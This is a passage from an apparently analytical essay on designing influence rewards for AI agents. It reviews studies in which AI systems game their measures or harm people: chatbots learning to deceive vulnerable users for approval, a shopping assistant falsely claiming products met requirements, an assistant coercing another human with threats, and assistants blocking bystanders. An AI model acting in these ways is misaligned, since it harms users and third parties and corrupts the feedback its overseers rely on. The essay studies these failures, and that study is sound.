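A gains-only bonus has this problem even with one action. It rewards positive errors and ignores negative ones, so a worthless action receives a bonus of about 0.40 on average. The original influence bonus has a similar weakness when it relies on a learned model. Suppose an agent ignores the influencer and goes left half the time, but the model predicts that it will go left 60 per cent of the time after one signal and 40 per cent after the other. The formula then gives about 0.03 bits of influence, although the true influence is zero.

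Selection does less damage when the actions differ in their true benefits. If those benefits also have a standard deviation of 1, the action with the highest estimate out of ten has an average estimate of 2.18 and an average true benefit of 1.09. The influencer does help, but on average it gets credit for twice as much help as it gave.

The danger is greater when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose one familiar action is known to give the other agent a benefit of 1, while ten unfamiliar actions give it nothing and their estimates have the same random errors as before. At least one unfamiliar action will look better than the familiar one about 82 per cent of the time. The more an influencer experiments, the more of these overestimated actions it will find.

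Experience can correct these mistakes. If the influencer tries an overrated action and the critic learns from what happens next, the estimate should fall. An estimate that stays fixed during training isn't corrected this way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human judges, trained a second to imitate it, and then optimised a language model's answers to score well on the second. The scores from the second model kept rising, but those from the first rose initially and then fell.

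### Acting on the source of the measurement

Errors of this kind exist before the influencer acts, but an influencer can also create errors by changing what the other agent believes or reports. The clearest evidence comes from language models that learn from their users' approval, because the user is both the agent being influenced and the source of the welfare estimate.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

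An average can hide the harm. Suppose an influencer makes 98 out of 100 agents better off by 5 and deceives the other two, who lose 5 each but report a gain of 5. The average reported gain is 5, and the true average is 4.8. A designer who saw that small gap would probably attribute it to noise.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a less extreme setting. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, who had a requirement such as a television with 8K resolution but could not see all the details of the products. A larger language model played the shoppers and rated the advice. Liang and colleagues measured each shopper's true benefit as

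- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- −1 if the product did not meet the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if it did.

When shoppers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but lowered their true benefit, which eventually became negative. One chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training also raised immediate ratings and lowered benefit for chatbots that recommended restaurants and courses.

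Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between foresight and hindsight. A shopper who rates advice immediately is predicting how the purchase will turn out, so the chatbot can earn a higher rating by making the shopper too optimistic. The deceived agent's critic in the apple example has the same flaw.

An influencer could also bribe the other agent to exaggerate its benefit. If the influencer's bonus rises by 0.5 for each point of benefit that the other agent reports, it can offer a gift worth 1 in return for a report that is 10 points too high. The influencer then gains 4, and the other agent gains 1.

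### Exaggeration by the influenced agent

The influenced agent may have its own reasons to distort the estimate. Suppose opening a door would reduce the influencer's reward by 6, and the welfare weight is 0.5. If the agent behind the door truthfully reports that it would gain 10, the influencer values this at 5 and leaves the door shut. If it claims 20, the influencer opens the door. When several agents need help, the one that exaggerates most will get it first.

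*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) analyses how far an agent can profit from such misreporting. A regulator pays people to make greener choices and offers more to those who are harder to persuade. A person who likes cycling might therefore get a larger payment for cycling by pretending to prefer driving.

Earlier models usually let people declare a false profile, which the regulator accepted at once. Araldo and colleagues have the regulator infer the profile from past choices instead. The would-be cyclist now has to act like a driver, which means sometimes taking the car when it would rather cycle, and losing the payment on those trips. The advantage of pretending in any round is

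advantage = gain from manipulation − cost of manipulation

A person who games the estimate gains by shifting the regulator towards higher payments. They lose out if they have to make choices that don't suit them to do this, but they avoid that loss when a declaration is enough.

Araldo and colleagues prove a limit on the gain in round t:

gain ≤ R × √[(t − 1) × I ÷ 2]

R is the difference in the pretender's expected benefit between the highest and lowest payments. I measures how different the pretender's choices can look from an honest person's in one round, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence with natural logarithms. In the first round the regulator has seen nothing, so pretending brings no gain. The limit grows as the regulator observes more choices and is lower when profiles are hard to tell apart. A regulator that learns slowly is less accurate but gives people less reason to pretend.

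If C is the lowest cost of pretending in any round, manipulation cannot pay in a round where

t < 1 + (2 ÷ I) × (C ÷ R)²

For example, if C is a fifth of R and I is 0.02, the right-hand side is 1 + 100 × 0.04 = 5, so pretending cannot produce a net gain in the first four rounds. After that, the formula no longer rules out a gain, though pretending may still be a bad idea.

In a simulation that Araldo and colleagues fitted to travel choices in London, people who tended to cycle received nothing for cycling, those who preferred public transport received £0.10 and those who preferred to drive received £0.90. Honest people did better on average than those who misrepresented their preferences when the regulator learned from people's choices, but worse when it accepted what people said about their preferences.

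This is an argument for estimating welfare from behaviour that an agent loses something by faking, rather than from reports it can fake without loss. An agent that could leave its box with a little effort, but wants to seem helpless, must stay inside and lose the time. This protection is limited because Araldo and colleagues assume that a pretender imitates one fixed profile throughout and doesn't plan further ahead. A learning agent might pretend only while the influencer was forming its estimate, then return to normal. Using behaviour also brings back the difficulty of telling what an agent wants from what it does.

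### Remedies and what they cost

The remedies below address different kinds of error. No published experiment appears to test them on an influence bonus, so the evidence for them comes from other settings, and the numerical examples are calculations.

A designer can subtract a penalty from uncertain estimates. In the earlier example, the choice was between ten unfamiliar, worthless actions and a familiar one worth 1. Subtracting two standard deviations from each unfamiliar estimate reduces the chance of choosing a worthless action from 82 to about 1 per cent. But the penalty also blocks unfamiliar ways of helping. If an unfamiliar action were really worth 2, the familiar one would still be chosen over it about 84 per cent of the time.

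The program also needs a measure of how uncertain each estimate is. A common approach is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Franzmeyer and colleagues used five networks for a simpler purpose in the game of tag, taking the median of their choice estimates to make the helpers' reward steadier. Disagreement won't reveal a mistake that all the models share, which could easily happen if they all learned from an agent that believed a lie.

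Another approach is to choose an action using one estimate and reward it using a second one with independent errors. If the influencer chooses among ten worthless actions, the first estimate of the chosen action still averages 1.54, but the second averages zero. On average, the signed bonus then doesn't reward the influencer for happening to find an overrated action. This works less well over a long training run, since the influencer will also learn which actions have second estimates that are too high. A measure kept out of training doesn't create an incentive to exploit its errors, so a designer can use it to check whether the reward is still tracking welfare.

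A check for gaming has to examine individual agents as well as the average. If 2 per cent of agents are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one. The designer must then measure that agent's welfare in a way the influencer has not affected, since a deceived agent will probably give the same answer if asked again.

Asking for a rating only after the outcome is known deals more directly with deception. Liang and colleagues tested this by showing simulated shoppers the likely result of their purchase before asking for a rating. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and true benefit. They then had 200 people use a chatbot trained on either immediate or later ratings. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 5 immediately after deciding what to buy, and again after learning whether the product met their requirement.

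| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left them worse off than if they had bought nothing and the other left them better off. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings had no significant correlation with true benefit. This is strong evidence that an agent's immediate approval can fail as a welfare estimate once an influencer has trained on it, at least when the influencer knows much more than the agent.

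The later rating still depends on what people find out. Those who bought nothing received no further information in the study, so if the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, they would not have known. A later rating could also miss influence that changed what a person wanted, since the person might now approve of it.

Real outcomes can take a long time to appear and may harm the people involved, so Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate them. They argue that even if the simulation contains errors, the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by distorting it, because the simulator doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper. Simulated hindsight therefore removes an incentive to deceive, but the chatbot could still learn to recommend products that the simulator happens to overrate. Liang and colleagues also note that a simple simulation may not capture consequences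 that unfold in many stages over a long period.

Finally, the designer can limit the bonus by capping the estimated benefit. Suppose the estimate credits a useless action with a benefit of 100, when no action can really provide more than 10. At a weight of 0.5, the influencer would give up as much as 50 of its own reward to take that action. With a cap of 10, it would give up no more than 5.

A cap on each step still lets the influencer collect many small false benefits. A cap on the whole episode prevents this, but it also removes the reason to open a second door once opening the first has earned the maximum reward. Either cap should apply only to gains. If it also limited the penalty for losses, an influencer that had already done enough harm to reach the limit could do more without further penalty.

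## Is benefit to the influenced agent the right condition?

Assume now that the program always estimates correctly how much better or worse off an influence leaves the other agent. A bonus for beneficial influence would then reward exactly what its designer intended. That could still be the wrong thing to reward, because some influence that benefits an agent seems objectionable and some that harms it seems fair.

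### Defining manipulation by its result

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) studies AI assistants that learn what their users want from what the users say and do. In an informal summary of this work, Ward (2022) defines manipulation by its effect on the target. One agent has an influence incentive over a second agent's action if the second would have acted differently had the first not played its best policy. This is a manipulation incentive if the influence lowers the second agent's utility, and a cooperation incentive if the influence raises it.

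A designer who uses these definitions doesn't need a list of forbidden tactics, since a new tactic counts as manipulation if it makes its target worse off. The designer also doesn't have to work out what a neural network believed or intended. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate aspects of manipulation, while Ward's definitions use only incentives and harm.

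Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with two teams that want vaccines during a pandemic. Each team has a human and an AI assistant, who share the reward

θ × (vaccines of type 1) + (1 − θ) × (vaccines of type 2)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is that human's preference. The assistants don't know θ. The humans say which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. If θ is 0.8 for one team and 0.2 for the other, for example, the rewards are

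| | First team (θ = 0.8) | Second team (θ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of type 1 | 72 | 18 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |

The first team's assistant can commit to destroying all the vaccines unless the second team's human gives in. That human's best response is to comply and stop answering truthfully, so the second assistant never learns what its own user wants. If truthful answers would have led to 50 vaccines of each type and the threat leads to 90 of type 1, the first team gains 22 and the second loses 32.

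As a remedy, Ward and colleagues propose a shared value prior, an assumption that all the humans want similar things. In the vaccine game, the assistants assume that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Making 90 of type 1 beats making 50 of each only if 90θ is more than 50, so θ must exceed 5/9, which is 1/18 above a half. If the humans name different types, their preferences lie on opposite sides of a half and less than 1/18 apart, so neither is strong enough to justify making 90 of one type. The second human's answer now helps the first assistant serve its own user, and the assistant would lose useful information if a threat silenced the second human.

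The remedy works only if the humans are similar and the assistant has more to gain from observing the other human than from controlling them. In the table the humans' preferences are 0.6 apart, and a first assistant that wrongly assumed they were close would settle for 50 of each and leave its user worse off by 22. Ward and colleagues argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the prior, because it helps agents learn about their rewards, but that reason disappears when the prior is false. They also warn that an assistant might interrogate the other human for information.

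Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Ward's summary that the solution is temporary at best, because the assistant can start manipulating the other human once it has learned all it can from them about its reward. Ward agreed and suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, perhaps by modelling preferences that change over time. The vaccine game is a worked example, so it shows how the prior could remove an incentive but not how trained agents would behave.

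### Deceived for its own good

An agent can choose between an apple worth 4 on the right and an apple worth 10 on the left. It wrongly believes that the path to the left carries a penalty of 8, so it expects only 2 from going left. The influencer falsely signals that the apple on the left is worth 30. The agent now expects 22, goes left and gets 10.

The lie leaves the agent 6 better off. With a signed bonus, the influencer earns as much for lying as it would for correcting the mistake about the path. Blocking the path to the right would earn the same amount, though it would force the agent's choice.

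Among people, such influence is a form of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the actor believes it will improve that person's welfare. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* gives the examples of a doctor who lies to a patient about her condition because the truth would probably make her severely depressed, and a teacher who tells a student that she is good at philosophy, hoping to make her work harder.

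If manipulation were wrong only because it harms people, there would be nothing wrong with manipulating somebody for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that most people find this implausible. In one of its examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. His manipulation seems justified on balance, but an honest way of helping her would have been better.

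*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) summarises the paternalist's argument as the claim that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. It describes two common objections. The first is that a policy of allowing paternalism tends to do more harm than good, or at least less good than a strict refusal would. The second is that paternalism violates a right to autonomy whatever its consequences.

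Perfect measurement would remove much of the practical objection, because a bonus based on the true benefit would never reward an interference that left the influenced agent worse off. It would also weaken the objection to lying. If the patient would rather know the truth, a complete measure of her welfare would count the lie as a loss because it thwarts her wish. Gerald Dworkin argues, against John Stuart Mill's near-total opposition to paternalism, that interfering with people's liberty for their own good can be justified in a significant range of cases.

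The autonomy objection remains. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator who helps somebody reach their goal still doesn't treat them as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Sarah Buss disputes the link with autonomy, pointing out that manipulated people still make their own choices and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in romantic love.

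It's unclear how far this debate applies to simple learning agents. If an agent is rewarded only for collecting apples, a lie that leads it to a better apple does it no harm by its own values. Any reason to protect its autonomy would have to come from something other than its reward, such as the interests of the people it serves.

### A condition on how influence works

A designer could require acceptable means as well as a good result. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to undermine a person's decision-making. It also separates harm caused by the process of influence from harm caused by its outcome.

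In the example with the two apples, a process condition would rule out both the lie and the blocked path. The agent loses nothing if the influencer can explain that the path is safe. But if the influencer can signal only the value of the apple, the agent ends up with 4 instead of 10. Anyone who supports an absolute process condition has to accept that loss.

In return, the condition gives some protection when welfare estimates are wrong. An influencer that never lies cannot raise a critic's estimate by deceiving the agent, even if the designer hasn't noticed that deception could raise it.

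Good means don't guarantee a good result either. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and can't know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The advice may be honest and well reasoned but still does harm. They also acknowledge that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach might cite good evidence about exercise while also shaming a client about their body.

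Testing both the means and the result makes a ban more lenient but a bonus stricter. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a draft European Union rule that would have banned AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that caused, or were likely to cause, significant harm to the person or to others. Because the ban applies only when both the means and the result are bad, it allows beneficial lies and honest advice that does harm. A bonus that requires both good means and a good result would not reward either of these.

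### Fair influence that leaves its target worse off

Two agents are running for the same apple, worth 10. One pretends to go left, the other follows, and the first takes the apple. This is manipulation by Ward's definition, but the encyclopedia lists trickery in games and athletic contests as a case where manipulation doesn't seem wrong at all.

Penalising such influence could leave the apple uneaten. If the signed bonus has a weight above 1, each agent would rather the other ate it, so both might hold back.

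An agent can also harm another by refusing it something. For example, an agent that rejects an exploitative contract leaves the proposer worse off than accepting would have. If the designer penalized every agent for causing harm, the penalty would discourage the refusals that protect agents from bad offers.

Other influence harms its target to protect somebody else. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Most philosophers would not call this wrong on balance. They disagree about whether the manipulation is still wrong to some extent, in which case Irving should use an honest method if one is available, or whether the usual presumption against manipulation doesn't apply. Retaliation by Reciprocators is a milder case, since the harm may teach the other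 agent to cooperate.

These cases are less of a problem for the gain condition than for a signed bonus or an outright ban. The gain condition only withholds the bonus, so an agent can still compete for the apple or reject the contract for its own extrinsic reward. But an influencer that could stop one agent from robbing another may get no extrinsic reward for doing so, and the gain condition gives it no other reason to act.

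### Collusion and bystanders

Two sellers who agree to raise their prices each benefit from the other's influence. They may also have been honest with each other and free to refuse. Their agreement therefore passes both a test of benefit and a test of fair process, even though their customers pay more. To object to it, the designer has to consider its effect on third parties.

An influencer can also accidentally harm a third party while helping somebody else. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes an assistant trained to help one simulated human, the user, while another, the bystander, pursued its own goal in the same small grid. The assistant wasn't given either goal. Its reward was one of four measures of the user's control or choice: an estimate of empowerment, a simpler substitute based on how much the user's final positions varied, and the discrete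 and entropic choice measures described earlier. The two humans followed fixed route-planning policies, and each received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. They could share a goal square, so they weren't competing for it.

In the first of four hand-designed grids, the assistant could push and pull boxes. It helped the user by pushing a box aside, but the box then blocked a hallway that the bystander needed. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had moved out of the way and left the box alone. The bystander also lost control in a grid where the assistant could only push boxes, and in another where it could move any box without being physically present. In the fourth grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. The bystander's loss of control was statistically significant for all four measures in every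 grid.

Yang and colleagues then created 110 variations of a push-and-pull grid by moving the goal and a key that the humans had to collect first. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. We can't infer from this how common such harm would be in other layouts, because the walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same. The designers had chosen a layout with a narrow passage and started the user trapped in a corner to make the effect easy to see.

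Another assistant was rewarded for the sum of both humans' empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the first assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user earned significantly less than with the first assistant.

The bystander in these grids is also an influenced agent, because the box changes where it can go. A benefit condition would have counted the harm to the bystander if it covered every agent whose behaviour changed, but not if it covered only the user. Neither version would count the loss to a customer who kept buying the same goods at the higher price.

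### Whose losses should count

A designer could count only the influenced agent's gain or loss, add up everyone's gains and losses, or forbid any influence that leaves someone worse off. The table applies these rules to invented cases, leaving out the influencer's own reward.

| Influence | Influenced agent | Third parties | Count only the influenced agent | Count everybody | Forbid any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
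| Gets a rival to raise prices too | +5 | −14 | +5 | −9 | Forbidden |
| Opens a door, which slightly delays another agent | +10 | −1 | +10 | +9 | Forbidden |
| Stops a thief | −5 | +20 | −5 | +15 | Forbidden |
| Gets an agent to clean while others eat | −10 | +30 | −10 | +20 | Forbidden |
| Tells two agents about a large patch of apples | +5 | +5 | +5 | +10 | Allowed |

Counting only the benefit to the influenced agent rewards collusion and discourages stopping the thief. Counting the total benefit to everyone corrects both problems, but it also rewards the influencer for sacrificing the cleaner. The total doesn't distinguish stopping the thief from sacrificing the cleaner, because in both cases the influenced agent loses something and others gain more.

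A rule against any loss protects the cleaner and the customers, but it also forbids opening the door. With many bystanders, it would forbid almost every action. If an action had an independent 5 per cent chance of harming each of 50 bystanders, it would harm at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time.

Compensation could make the rule less strict. The agent that gains 10 from the open door could give the delayed agent 1, leaving nobody worse off. This requires agents to be able to transfer rewards, and it would be a bad way to deal with the thief, because agents could then threaten to steal unless they were compensated.

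A better way to separate the thief from the cleaner is to measure losses against what each agent could fairly expect. The thief had no claim to the stolen goods, so stopping it takes nothing it was entitled to, whereas the cleaner could expect a share of the apples. The same baseline would allow a trick in a fair race, since a competitor is entitled only to a chance at the apple. This answers many of the objections to a benefit condition, but it requires the designer to decide in advance what each agent is entitled to.

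In the first grid from Yang and colleagues, forbidding losses to bystanders might not have reduced the help the user received, because the assistant could have helped equally well without moving the box. They did not test such a rule. An experiment could compare it with the two rewards they did test, in layouts with and without a narrow passage, to see how often protecting bystanders requires giving the user less help.

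### What evidence could decide

Researchers choosing between a condition on outcomes, a condition on process, or both need cases where the means and the result vary separately. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both the means and the result in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a question about public policy, finance or health, then either discussed it with a language model or read information cards. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anybody. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to commit to actions based on it, including some involving money.

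The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring results. But the study doesn't show which condition is better, because it counted any change of mind as success, including changes produced by good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues also avoided causing participants real harm, for ethical reasons.

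A more direct study could give people honest or manipulative advice, with each kind leading some people to a slightly better choice and others to a slightly worse one. The researchers would then tell people how the advice worked and how much it had helped or harmed them, and ask whether they would accept that kind of advice again. If people rejected manipulation even when it had helped them, an outcome condition would miss something they care about. If they objected only when manipulation had left them worse off, the main argument for a process condition would be that it guards against errors in measuring benefit. The answers would not prove that anyone's objection was morally correct.

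Using artificial agents, researchers could train influencers under each condition, first with an exact measure of the other agent's welfare and then with errors added to the measure. The game would need to allow helpful lies, harmful truths and collusion against a third agent. A process condition would be a useful safeguard if it prevented losses when the measure contained errors. Training with the exact measure would show how much help the condition blocked. The researchers could also move the influencers to a new game where lying no longer helps the other agent. If influencers trained only on outcomes kept lying there, that would be a reason to restrict the means of influence even in games where lying had been beneficial.
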